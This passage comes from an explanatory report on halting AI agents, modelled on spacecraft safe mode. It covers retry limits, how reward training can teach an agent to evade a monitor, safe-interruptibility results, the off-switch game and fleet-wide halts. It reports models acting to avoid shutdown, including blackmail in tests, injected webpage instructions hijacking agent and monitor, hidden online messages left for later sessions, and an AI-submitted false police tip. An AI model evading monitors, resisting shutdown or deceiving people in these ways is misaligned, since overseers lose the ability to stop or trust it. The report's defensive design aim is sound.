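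The person reviewing a halt needs evidence independent of the agent's account. Shavit and colleagues warn that a model asked to justify itself afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning. They recommend keeping a ledger of every action, which the reviewer can compare with the webpages, messages and instructions the agent received.

The reviewer then has to remove the cause. If the agent followed a malicious instruction on a webpage or a mistaken note in its memory, restarting it will bring the problem back, as restarting Spirit did while the files stayed in its flash memory. The reviewer can restore permissions one at a time, first reading, then drafting, and finally spending, so that a recurring problem shows up before it can do much damage.

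Careful recovery takes a lot of staff time when halts are frequent. A spacecraft team may spend three days on one safe-mode entry because it has only one spacecraft. Suppose a company has 1,000 halts a day and each takes 20 minutes to review. The reviews would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working full time, so the company would be under strong pressure to automate the restart.

Fortunately, an agent is replaceable. The company can abandon a halted task, keep the records, and look only at the serious cases. But starting a fresh copy of the same model on the same task, with the same permissions, is an automatic restart under another name. If the task itself leads the model towards a harmful action every time, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through in ten attempts is

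1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or 40 per cent.

With one retry, it is just under 10 per cent. The retry limit should therefore apply to the task, however many copies of the agent attempt it.

### When the agent gains from avoiding the halt

Engineers write the rules for a spacecraft's fault protection in advance, and nothing rewards the software for finishing an observation. But AI developers often train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and this training can also reward avoiding a halt.

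Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 if a monitor halts it, and that the chance of a halt is 20 per cent. Its expected reward is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

An agent that evades the monitor always finishes its task and receives a reward of 1, which is 0.2 more than it would average otherwise. Training tends to reinforce whatever earns more reward, so an agent that happens to find a way around the monitor may learn to use it. This can happen even if the agent has no fear of being turned off and no rule about protecting itself.

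Paying the agent for accepting a halt seems an obvious remedy. The results depend on the price:

| Reward for a halt | Expected reward without dodging | Gain from dodging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 1.2 | 1.04 | −0.04 |

If a halt earns the agent 1.2 times the reward for finishing its task, the agent does best by causing a halt every time. If the two rewards are equal, it still has no reason to do difficult work when it can easily set off the monitor.

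*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) instead proposes keeping the agent from learning anything from its interruptions. The paper treats an interruption as an action that someone forces on the agent, and calls an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Two standard learning methods differ in how they handle interruptions. Sarsa estimates the value of a step from what the agent actually did next, including forced stops, while Q-learning uses the best action the agent could have taken next.

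In the example, suppose that dodging the halt takes extra effort, which lowers the agent's reward from 1 to 0.9. Sarsa learns to dodge because it values the ordinary route at 0.8, the average over finished and halted attempts. Q-learning does not learn to dodge because it values the ordinary route at 1, based on the best action available, which was to finish. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

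Their proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, which is realistic only in small, simple environments. It also covers only what an agent learns from interruptions during training, not what a model has already learned from human writing, such as that a switched-off machine cannot finish its work. Developers generally train language-model agents with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the agent actually did, so they cannot assume the result applies.

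The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues described in a 2016 paper of that name, gives an agent a reason to accept being turned off. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. In an invented case, the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Its choices are worth

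acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching itself off: 0

letting the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the off switch to the person, who will stop the plan only if it is bad. This advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty, because if it were sure that the plan was good, the person's decision would add nothing. It also depends on the person's judgement. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e, and acting at once is better when e is above 0.4.

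For a system that people cannot reach in time, the game's more serious assumption is that the person answers promptly. If waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by more than 4 in this example, the robot does better by acting immediately. The game also assumes that the robot already aims to give people what they want, which developers cannot yet guarantee. It is a good argument for building agents that remain uncertain about their instructions, but it does not replace a halt that works when nobody is there.

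In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, although Anthropic attributes this in its own models partly to stories about evil AI and believes newer ones no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

A designer who cannot be sure what an agent has learned should put the halt outside the agent's control. Shavit and colleagues say agents should be unable to tamper with a shutdown, and suggest that both the company running the agent and the owner of the computers be able to stop it if the user can't. The monitor needs the same protection, because if it is another AI model that reads the same webpages, a malicious instruction that takes over the agent may take over the monitor too. Hitomi's Sun check had a similar flaw and failed because it relied on the attitude estimate it was supposed to test. The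 purchasing agent's spending monitor should therefore get its figures from the bank rather than from the agent's records.

### A usable template or a misleading comparison

Two of the sources connect AI and spacecraft directly. Djebko and colleagues put a learned controller on a satellite, and Chapin and colleagues put one on a space-station robot. Article 14 does not mention spacecraft, and Shavit and colleagues use a business meeting as the example for their fallback. This report infers the similarities between the fallback and safe mode, and between the expiring permit and a command-loss timer, from the function of each mechanism.

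The best argument for using safe mode as a template is that a halt does not require anyone to understand the fault. Researchers still disagree about why models misbehave, but designers can build a halt without waiting for them to agree. A spending limit or an expired credential stops an agent whether it misunderstood its instructions, followed a malicious webpage or learned a bad habit in training. Engineers can test either mechanism without predicting everything the agent might do.

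The template fits best where AI controls machinery. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) designed its Safeguarded AI programme around mathematical models of the system an AI will control and the limits the AI must respect. A backup controller is meant to take over if the AI can no longer be relied on to stay within those limits. This approach resembles runtime assurance and also depends mainly on a backup known to be safe. Engineers may be able to find one for a power grid or a chemical plant. For an agent that can use any website, nobody knows how to write a complete list of what must not happen or how to build a controller that prevents it.

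The comparison with spacecraft is limited because a spacecraft is one object, so halting it stops everything that was going wrong. A company may run 10,000 copies of the same model, and halting one leaves 9,999 with the same flaw. At the hypothetical rate of two actions a second each, they could take about 12 million actions during a 10-minute permit. Halting every copy after one alarm would prevent this, but a single false alarm would then interrupt every customer. A reasonable compromise is to halt the copies that share instructions with the one that raised the alarm or recently read the same material, and give the rest tighter limits until someone has investigated.

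The effects of an agent's work also remain after the agent stops. Its messages stay in inboxes and its software changes stay in use. It might even have stored information online for a later session to find, which Shavit and colleagues raise as an open problem for monitoring. While a spacecraft designer can treat the emergency as over once the spacecraft is stable in safe mode, an AI designer also needs a way to trace what the agent sent, to whom, and which other systems acted on it.

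Halting Claude a second after it submitted the false tip in Philadelphia would have made no difference. Someone still had to tell the police the tip was false, and that didn't happen until nine days after Anthropic found it.
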